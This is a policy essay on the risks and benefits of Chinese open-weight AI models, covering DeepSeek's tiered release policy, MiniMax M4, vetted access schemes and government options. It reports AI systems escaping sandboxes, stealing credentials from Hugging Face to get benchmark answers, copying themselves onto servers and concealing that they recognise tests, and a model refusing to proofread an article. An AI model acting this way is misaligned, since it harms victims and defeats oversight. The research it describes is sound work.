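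Network equipment needs security updates, and the company that supplies them can change what the equipment does or leave it unrepaired. But a file of weights stays the same unless its owner changes it, so the owner can test one version, keep it for years, and test the next before switching. Airbnb's copies of Qwen would still work even if Beijing banned Chinese developers from dealing with Americans.

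DoorDash's case also suggests that replacing the models would not take the years and billions that the report warns of. The company told the committees that it could need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash has many engineers, though, and a small business might take longer.

The comparison understates how hard it can be to find a model. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a mast, but a renamed model inside somebody else's software may go unnoticed, as Composer 2 shows. The chairmen make this point themselves, and propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, to deal with it.

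Buyers also depend on Chinese companies for future models. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. An unnamed lawyer at an international firm told Nikkei Asia that open-source AI was probably becoming China's "new chokehold", alongside rare earths. But a factory that runs out of rare earths has to stop, while a company that can't get new Chinese models can keep using its old ones as it looks for a replacement. Its competitors may have better models in the meantime.

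### Links with the Chinese military

An annex to the House report says that people associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the unit and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

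The committees' evidence from purchasing records is firmer. In a July notice, the military specified DeepSeek for a cyber range and asked for support for "intelligent attack". In a May notice, it sought DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run on a military network cut off from the internet. These records show what the military wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a real operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

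The purchases don't show that the developers cooperated, because any army can download published weights. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese defence researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train military AI systems. A tender in China also doesn't change the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. The visits to Zhipu are more relevant to foreign users. If a military unit could influence how Zhipu trains its models, a hidden trigger would be more plausible, but the committees have not published evidence of such influence.

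### If Chinese releases stopped

Criminals would keep the models they already have, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and the small DeepSeek models that many attackers preferred in the autumn of 2026. Attacks using these models could therefore continue much as before.

New open-weight models would still come from other countries. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra are among the strongest American ones, and in August 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Meta released Muse Glimmer. The main European developer is the French company Mistral.

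American open-weight models are clearly behind Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The ranking doesn't show the size of the gap, so it can't be converted into a lag in months. The gap also varies by skill. In late 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss did better than Moonshot's newer Kimi K2 Thinking on CAISI's hacking challenges.

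A halt would therefore mainly delay the next advance. An open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would probably arrive later if it had to come from Nvidia, Meta or Mistral, and defenders would have more time to prepare. The delay might not last, because companies that now build on Qwen and Kimi would want a substitute and some American developer would have good reason to supply one. The House chairmen want the government to help supply one. An American replacement would address worries about Beijing's influence, but its developer couldn't monitor or recall the copies either.

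## What would be lost if the weights were withheld?

Security teams would lose a tool they can run privately and that no provider can refuse them, and safety researchers would lose models whose internals they can examine. Everyone would depend more on the few companies that run the strongest systems. Smaller open models, or vetted access to closed ones, could partly make up for this. The claim that openness helps defenders more than attackers is less convincing when a model is stronger than those already public, and least convincing when the model would give attackers an ability they can't get elsewhere.

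### The Hugging Face investigation

From 9 to 13 July 2026, an AI agent, later found to be OpenAI's, moved through Hugging Face's internal systems, stealing passwords and keys. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with their safeguards reduced. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers.

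Hugging Face didn't know any of this when it began to investigate the more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first gave the logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

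Staff then ran a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. The intruding agent had scrambled its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff found after GLM-5.2 helped decode it. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, left the company's systems.

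Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clément Delangue went further on X and called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions, Soni and Singh reported for Reuters. Hugging Face has an obvious interest in open models, but OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using them to reconstruct the attack when the two companies got in touch.

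The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a privately run model with few restrictions can be valuable in an emergency, but weaker evidence that the model has to be Chinese or close to the frontier. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help. That overlooks American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, which Hugging Face could have run in the same way. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention trying one, so it is unclear whether a weaker model would have been good enough.

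### Would vetted access have served as well?

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their filters for defenders whose identity they have checked. In April 2026, OpenAI was extending its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TechInformed. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) listed malware analysis and reverse engineering among the tasks open to approved defenders. Approved defenders could therefore do work much like Hugging Face's on a closed model two months before the attack, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the scheme only afterwards.

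Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October, also covers incident response. Anthropic aims to approve defenders within two days, but that could be nearly half of an intrusion lasting four and a half days, so a company needs to apply in advance. Even after approval, the filters may still block some permitted work.

If Hugging Face had arranged such access beforehand, it could probably have done much of the analysis on a closed model, but it would have had to send the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, to another company. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some customers. OpenAI may limit access to its most permissive models for customers who want it to retain none of their data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

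Providers have a good reason for these conditions. Soni and Singh point out that attackers have fooled closed models by posing as defenders, so a provider that believed every claimed emergency would help criminals too. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told them that the American companies should redesign how they grant access rather than abandon safety.

Z.ai offers a different kind of evidence for openness. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-risk, some in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) quotes the company's slogan that an open world needs an "open shield". But Z.ai announced these results before it published GLM-5.3's weights, while it was giving selected security partners access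 in controlled environments. The results are a reason to give defenders access to strong models, though a company can do that without publishing the weights.

### Research that needs the weights

Someone who uses a model through an API sees only what it writes. A researcher with the weights can also record and alter the model's internal activity, and retrain the model. Tse and colleagues note that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Researchers used this access to Alibaba's Qwen models in two 2026 studies.

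*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get the truth from a model that conceals it. Researchers usually train a model to lie for this purpose, but the lies of such a model may be unusually easy to catch. The team used Qwen3 as a more natural case, because it often makes false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answers correctly. They asked each of 90 questions ten times and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. They counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

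The smaller of the two models they studied most closely gave 26% of the facts in its answers, and 73% after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been stored in the model. When the researchers showed it one of its own answers as if another model had written it, it assessed the answer's truth almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. None of their methods eliminated all false answers.

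The second study is about models that recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators usually look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11% for Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, however, it identified them 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%.

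Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. On the HarmBench prompts, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers, rising to 94% when the instructions described the conversation as an evaluation, so it seems to follow the model's view of its situation. The team then tried three families of tools for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity. None worked reliably, even though the model was relying on fairly obvious clues, which suggests that examining a model's internals may not reveal when it recognises a test but doesn't say so.

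Closed developers can run such studies themselves or give outsiders access, but outsiders need their permission. Hanna Foerster told Hall that academics who study what models can do in an attack have a much harder time getting special access than those who work on defence.

A better objection is that most of this work doesn't need the most dangerous models. The Qwen models in these experiments had between 8 and 32 billion weights. When Casademunt and colleagues extended their study to DeepSeek's R1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, they dropped every method that required the weights, because the models were too large to handle. If Chinese companies had withheld only their largest models, both studies could have gone ahead almost unchanged. The groups that would lose out are the better-funded ones that want to check whether findings on small models also hold for large ones.

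Researchers in China would lose most if Chinese weights disappeared altogether. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44% of 2026 papers that relied on a single family of language models used an open-weight one, and that Chinese models accounted for the recent growth in open-weight use. After adjustment for other differences between papers, 37.1% of those with a Chinese affiliation used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Papers without such a link used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones, but use of Llama and Mistral, the main Western alternatives, fell between 2025 and 2026.

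Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that open-weight developers release too little, and that science needs fully open-source models. In the Qwen3 study, for example, the researchers could show that the model was hiding facts, but without Alibaba's training data they couldn't trace which examples had taught it to do so.

### Privacy, independence and cost

Self-hosting also protects an organisation from the decisions of governments and model providers. The American government banned Claude Fable in June 2026 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026) reports that high bills and a fight over export controls on Anthropic's models made a cheaper, more controllable alternative seem more urgent. Providers' own rules can also get in the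 way. Fable 5 refused even to proofread Willison's article about the Hugging Face attack and passed the job to a weaker model. By contrast, when Moonshot withdrew Kimi K2.5 from its service in August, anyone with a copy could keep using it.

People who can't run a large model themselves have less of this independence. They rely on an inference host, though they can move to another that offers the same weights. Closed providers are also trying to meet the demand for privacy. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep their stored data in cloud systems they control, but it would still decide who may use the model and for what.

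Open weights matter for access because few organisations can afford to train a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Adapting or using a published model is far cheaper. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones for many routine tasks. Savings that large could make AI affordable for a school system or clinic in a poor country that otherwise couldn't use it at all.

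But a model can be cheap without published weights, as Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max shows. Even when weights are published, not everyone can run the largest models. Kimi K3 needs about 24 expensive processors, so most users in poor countries would have to use it through a host, much as they would use a closed model. The models they could run themselves are small, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

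Developers could therefore withhold their strongest models, keep publishing small ones, and preserve much of the benefit for poorer users. But those users would lose the competition between hosts that keeps down the price of the strongest open models. The compromise will also become harder to maintain as small models improve. Some with about 30 billion weights can already break into a poorly protected server and copy themselves onto it.

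### A few companies in control

Hall reports two objections to restrictions from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Stoica doubts that limits on American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere once capable models are freely available. This is a good argument against restricting only American companies, but it doesn't settle whether Moonshot or Z.ai should publish a stronger model next year. Stoica also objects that restrictions would leave the strongest systems in the hands of a few companies.

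Under its vetted access scheme, Anthropic offers its most permissive level of hacking help to teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and it reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government". A foreign central bank that wanted this help would need approval from an American company and, in effect, from Washington. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers keep them closed, while others might enable serious misuse if released.

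Publishing a model's weights spreads the ability to use it much more widely than the ability to make the next one. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that volunteers can write open-source software with little more than their own time, while somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity to train a model. If the accusations of distillation are right, open developers also depend on closed developers' spending. A handful of companies would still choose what to train and whether to publish it. But an open competitor a few months behind limits how much the leading companies can charge and whom they can shut out.

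### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that defenders are at a disadvantage if safety rules restrict them while attackers have capable models. Willison likewise fears that limits meant to make people safer may make them less safe. Both object mainly to the filters on closed models, and providers could address much of their complaint by giving more defenders vetted access.

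Showing that publishing weights helps defenders on balance requires more. Defenders would have to be able to use the model as well as attackers can and repair their systems before attackers exploit the flaws. Attackers would also need to have comparable tools already, so that the release gave them little new.

Anyone can download open weights, so defenders don't need permission to use them. The company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hackers on Russian-language forums were also discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. But some people can make more use of the weights than others. Hugging Face had servers and specialists ready, while a small water company probably has neither. An attacker also needs hardware and some skill,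 but can steal the hardware and choose the weakest of thousands of targets.

Hugging Face could fix the security flaws in its systems within days because it ran them itself, but hospitals and factories often use equipment that they can't easily switch off or update. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in April that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. A model can speed up the search for flaws, but each flaw Z.ai reported still needs a working fix, and users still have to install it.

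The arguments for withholding and for publishing weights both depend on whether attackers already have comparable tools. Publishing a model no stronger than those already in circulation adds little risk, because attackers have copies of those. They also misuse closed models, as in the espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

The second assumption is wrong for a model much more capable than existing open ones. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a test network that Kimi K3.1 Pro could not breach. Attackers who can't get past OpenAI's safeguards have no equal substitute today, and publishing the weights of an equally capable model would permanently give them one. Defenders would get the model on the same day, but they could protect only the systems they repaired before attackers reached them.

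## What are Chinese developers and Beijing doing about the risk?

Some Chinese companies have begun to hold back certain models or capabilities. In December 2026 DeepSeek published rules for deciding which weights it will release, and MiniMax postponed releasing its newest weights until it had finished safety tests. These measures are voluntary. Chinese law regulates AI services offered to the public in China, but it doesn't yet limit the publication of weights based on how dangerous a model is. The government has both encouraged open release and warned about its risks.

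### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its "systemic risk" policy on its website. The policy appears to be the first Chinese one of its kind written specifically for open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In the summary, DeepSeek says it will keep publishing weights because this speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect the models, and allows users to keep their data on their own machines.

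The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). A model's tendencies matter because one that can deceive people but isn't inclined to is less worrying than one that deceives them unprompted. Tendencies offer less reassurance about misuse of published weights, since a user can change them by fine-tuning the model.

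DeepSeek assesses and approves hosted and open release separately because the filters on its own service don't apply when others run the weights. A model that it clears for its website may still fail the assessment for open release. DeepSeek must also test every model it plans to publish, and do so without the service's filters, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This test is weaker than OpenAI's for gpt-oss because OpenAI's researchers also fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous.

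### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the frontier models that people can use only through a controlled service. The result puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | The model's ability | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
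| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek rates a model separately in each risk area, regardless of its overall ranking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). A model with mediocre general scores could still be rated L3 in biology.

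The red-line analysis compares the estimated risk remaining after all safeguards with a red line, a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release, which in practice means those in the weights. At L3, it may publish only if the remaining risk is below the red line by some margin.

L3 is therefore not a complete ban. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show a large enough margin.

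DeepSeek's staff must also record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and how much the release adds to the risk, by itself and cumulatively. The cumulative figure is useful because it makes them consider the total danger as well as the small amount each release adds.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the company's other options, including pausing the release, choosing another version of the model and removing the dangerous abilities.

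DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to push a model through. But the committee is part of the company, and 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

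After a release, DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about the model and accept complaints through a published contact. It also plans for the licence and terms of use to cover the harms the policy identifies. DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT License, which doesn't prohibit any particular use, so it would need separate terms or a different licence, though neither would do much to deter criminals.

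### How a model can change tier without changing

The tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scored 65 would be L2, so the committee would have to approve its release and the company would have to carry out a red-line analysis.

A competitor then publishes weights that score 70. DeepSeek's model still scores 65, but it is now L1, so DeepSeek can publish it after a normal assessment. The upper boundary moves in the same way. A model that scores 82 would be L3 today but would become L2 as soon as a closed company released one that scored 90.

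There is a good reason for this design, since holding back a model that scores 65 offers little protection if attackers can already download one that scores 70. But the comparison leaves out price and how readily a model complies, which seem to have drawn attackers to DeepSeek's small Flash models in the autumn of 2026. Those models would probably have been L1, as would DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Concordia AI found less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area it tested. The new tiers would probably not have held back any of the DeepSeek models that attackers are known to have used, unless the normal assessment had found a reason to.

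### If several companies followed the same rules

If Moonshot and Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's tiers, the first company to publish a model stronger than all existing open ones would have to meet the L2 conditions. Its competitors could then publish equally strong models under almost the same conditions, but anything slightly weaker would be L1. A company could therefore avoid the extra work by waiting for a rival to go first and then publishing a slightly weaker model.

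The least cautious company would have the most influence, because once it published a strong model, the L2 boundary would rise for everyone, even if that company had no safety policy. The L3 boundary wouldn't necessarily limit the rise, because closed models keep improving too. Only the red lines are supposed to stay fixed, and DeepSeek doesn't have to do a red-line analysis for an L1 model.

The strictest conditions would seldom apply now, because Chinese open-weight models usually trail the frontier by several months. That could change if the closed developers slowed down. Liu notes that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. A delay this short probably won't let anyone catch up, but the best Chinese models might well reach L3 after a pause of a year.

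### MiniMax M4

MiniMax, an AI developer based in Shanghai, launched its M4 model on the same day that DeepSeek published its policy. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights, almost as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and MiniMax says the model leads Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks the company tested. For now, M4 is available only through MiniMax's own products and API. The company will release the weights after internal and outside safety tests, which it hopes to complete within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

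MiniMax had reasons to be careful because, in its tests, M4 found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that M4 also combined several flaws to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its systems.

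M4 also broke several published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before. MiniMax had described similar results on 20 November, from a model that it called only "MiniMax's Internal Model". One target was Waterfall-256, a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that should identify it. The model found a method that takes 0.045 seconds on a single processor core to make two different files with the same code. Waterfall-256 was a candidate for an American standard but never became one, so this doesn't endanger ordinary internet traffic. The result shows that the model can find new flaws as well as repeat known ones.

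MiniMax responded by making two versions of M4. The public version lacks some of these abilities, and the company will offer them separately to what Ma calls "a limited set of compliant domestic research institutions". TrustList's *MiniMax M4* describes this second version as a "Cyber edition" for approved security researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly give vetted defenders more help with hacking, but MiniMax limits access to China. A foreign company in Hugging Face's position could use only the public version.

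How long the restriction lasts after release will depend on how MiniMax made it. If the company only trained M4 to refuse, others can probably remove the refusals for a small sum. A restriction made by filtering the training data would last longer, but filtering is poorly suited to skills so close to ordinary programming. The outside testers could find out how well the restriction holds by trying to restore the missing abilities before MiniMax releases the weights.

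### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Alibaba took a similar approach with Qwen4-Max in November. According to Stan, it removed training data intended to improve the model's attack skills and kept data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws. It also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

These changes followed criticism of earlier Qwen models. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said that the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

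Alibaba also kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed, though probably not only for safety. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports of a January 2026 dispute inside the company between the technical team, which wanted to publish all weights, and managers, who cared more about API income. Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. That model is about the size of the Qwen models that, in tests, have broken into servers and copied themselves.

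Ma writes that Tencent and Moonshot have also reportedly announced new restrictions to curb misuse, but gives no details. Moonshot's record up to November suggests little caution. It published Kimi K3's weights a day early, four days after the British and American institutes warned about the model's hacking ability.

### What the different limits can do

A delay gives testers and defenders time to prepare, but it does little good if the developer has already decided to release the model whatever the tests show. The most informative result would therefore be MiniMax or DeepSeek cancelling a release.

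Removing an ability changes the model's weights, so it is the only one of these measures that still has an effect when people run the model on their own machines, at least until somebody restores the ability.

Limits on a hosted service, such as filters and checks on who gets the stronger version, work best for a model like Qwen4-Max, which nobody outside Alibaba can download. If MiniMax publishes M4's weights, users will be able to avoid such limits.

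### What Chinese law covers

China's rules on generative AI came into force on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, as *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) explains. They don't apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering such a service, so uploading weights for people abroad to download doesn't by itself bring a company under the rules.

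Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also have to register. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes technology news, reports that about 2,353 firms had registered 3,739 tools by April 2025. It says that the authorities often explain little when they reject an application, and that the limits of the rules' exemptions for open-source AI are unclear.

These rules do more to control what chatbots tell Chinese users than to prevent someone from using a downloaded model to attack a foreign bank. Someone who self-hosts a model in China has to follow them only if they offer it to the public.

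However, the government can act without a specific law. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that it could stop a company from publishing weights "through legal or other means", and concludes that officials did not regard the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable. That seems likely for such prominent models, although officials may not have examined each one closely.

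### Xi Jinping's speech

Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The Wire China quotes Xi's call to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Some observers took this to mean China had decided in favour of open weights.

Webster thinks they read too much into it. Xi presented four views on AI, and openness was part of the first. In the second, he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. He ended the speech by appealing for better measures against loss of control. Chinese officials had also been using the phrase "open source and openness" since 2017, before large language models existed. The speech is therefore good evidence that the leadership likes open source in general, but little evidence of whether the government would allow the release of a particular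 dangerous model.

### A tiered system for the whole country

Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into legal tiers. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Cheung and Wang describe one such scheme. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented it in May 2026 at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source technology would only require registration. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally be barred from openly releasing technology that affects national security, or could do so only within strict limits.

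Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the criterion about computer systems would cover almost every good programming model, so the government would have to set a minimum level of ability for listing a model.

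These are still proposals. But in late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained to the public the reasoning behind tiers. The Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At those meetings, officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

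The talk of leaks and export controls suggests that part of the aim is to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors. This could lead to different decisions from a policy concerned only with misuse. A very capable but fairly harmless model might stay in China because of its value, while a cheap model of little value might remain available even though attackers liked it. For the most advanced models, the two aims would have much the same effect, since a company can't publish weights on the open internet for Chinese users alone.

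### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0

Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, have jointly published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0. DeepSeek's own policy refers to the framework's categories of red lines, according to ChinaTechNews. The framework is voluntary, but if several developers used the same red lines, they would have a common limit, which separate company policies can't provide. That limit wouldn't rise whenever one of them published a stronger model.

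Concordia AI, which also worked with Z.ai on its framework and tested V4 Pro for DeepSeek, has a large role in these efforts. Having one experienced organisation involved helps the companies use consistent methods, but a danger Concordia overlooked might go unnoticed at several of them.

### Will Beijing tighten the rules?

The argument that Beijing will tighten control rests partly on its past behaviour. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. DeepSeek's success had restored their confidence, so tighter control might follow. In July 2026 Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models approached the abilities of Claude Mythos, China might decide they were too dangerous to release openly.

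Webster thinks the government hasn't decided. It wants both development and security, and so far openness has brought Chinese companies large commercial benefits. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to published models. Government offices, banks and the army can also run those models offline, so no foreign provider can cut them off.

Chinese leaders may not feel as strong as the Carnegie argument requires, either. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changed little, because few people had enough computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States already had better ones. This is a reasonable point about national security, but a criminal needs far less hardware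 to attack a company than a state would need to threaten China.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, since the authorities already monitor Chinese internet users closely and the models have some political censorship built in. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. When Webster wrote this in August, the British and American tests had put Chinese models well behind the frontier in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on some of the same institute's harder tests, and criminals have used DeepSeek's models in real attacks. Most of the victims named so far are outside China, and some of the attackers may have been working for the Chinese state.

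The evidence up to December fits Webster's view better. Officials did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro in November, more than a year after the Carnegie analysis and four months after Witzke's warning. But they are clearly considering limits, and a major attack inside China could speed up a decision. The state newspaper Global Times, which published Ma's article, has presented the companies' own restrictions favourably. It quoted Liu Wei, a Chinese researcher, who called them stricter conditions for releasing frontier models and "not an abandonment of open sourcing".

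### What outsiders can check

| Measure | Status | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's tiers and red lines | Voluntary | The policy and a summary of each assessment, but not necessarily the full analysis |
| MiniMax's delay and reduced abilities | Voluntary | When the weights appear, and then how easily someone can restore the abilities |
| Alibaba's removal of attack data | Voluntary | How the hosted model behaves, but not what was in the training data |
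| The 2023 rules on AI services | Law | The text and the lists of approved services, but often not the reasons for a decision |
| National tiers for open weights | Proposal | Nothing yet |

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every release. In it, the company will confirm that it assessed the model under its policy, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why it released the model. This is more than DeepSeek offered before. DIGITIMES cites a South China Morning Post report that the company had once completed a risk evaluation without disclosing its scope or timing.

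The policy doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so outsiders might learn that the company considered the margin sufficient but not how it reached that conclusion. ChinaTechNews suggests that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may have to run their own tests before using the weights for high-risk purposes.

Outsiders can repeat DeepSeek's tests on the same weights once it publishes a model, but by then the release cannot be reversed. If DeepSeek keeps a model closed, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did so because the model was dangerous or because it could earn more from the API.

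## What can governments outside China do?

Governments outside China can slow the development of new Chinese models, restrict who uses the existing ones at work, and help likely victims prepare. They cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The United States has acted most firmly on chips, while many of its other options are still proposals. The European Union has the broadest law on the models themselves but would struggle to enforce it against a company with no business in Europe. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI safety, but apparently have not agreed on anything about published weights.

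| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on renting advanced chips | American rule in force since 19 November | None |
| Penalties for distillation | Bill in the House of Representatives | None |
| Trade blacklisting | In force against Z.ai | Almost none |
| Liability for inference hosts | Apparently no American federal law | Would cover copies that hosts run |
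| Procurement bans | Partly in force | Cover copies that agencies and their suppliers run |
| Customer checks by cloud firms | Partly required by the chip rule | Could cover copies on rented machines |
| Disclosure of the models in use | Proposals | Would cover lawful business use |
| Shared threat information and faster patching | Partly in force, often voluntary | Protect the targets but leave the copies alone |
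| Support for American open models | Proposals, and a bill that advanced in September | None |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | Little |

Several of the American proposals come from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee. It groups its recommendations, which have no legal force, under five headings: build the American alternative; know what is running; share threat information and strengthen defences; impose costs on illicit extraction; and set durable rules and work with allies. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

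### Chips and distillation

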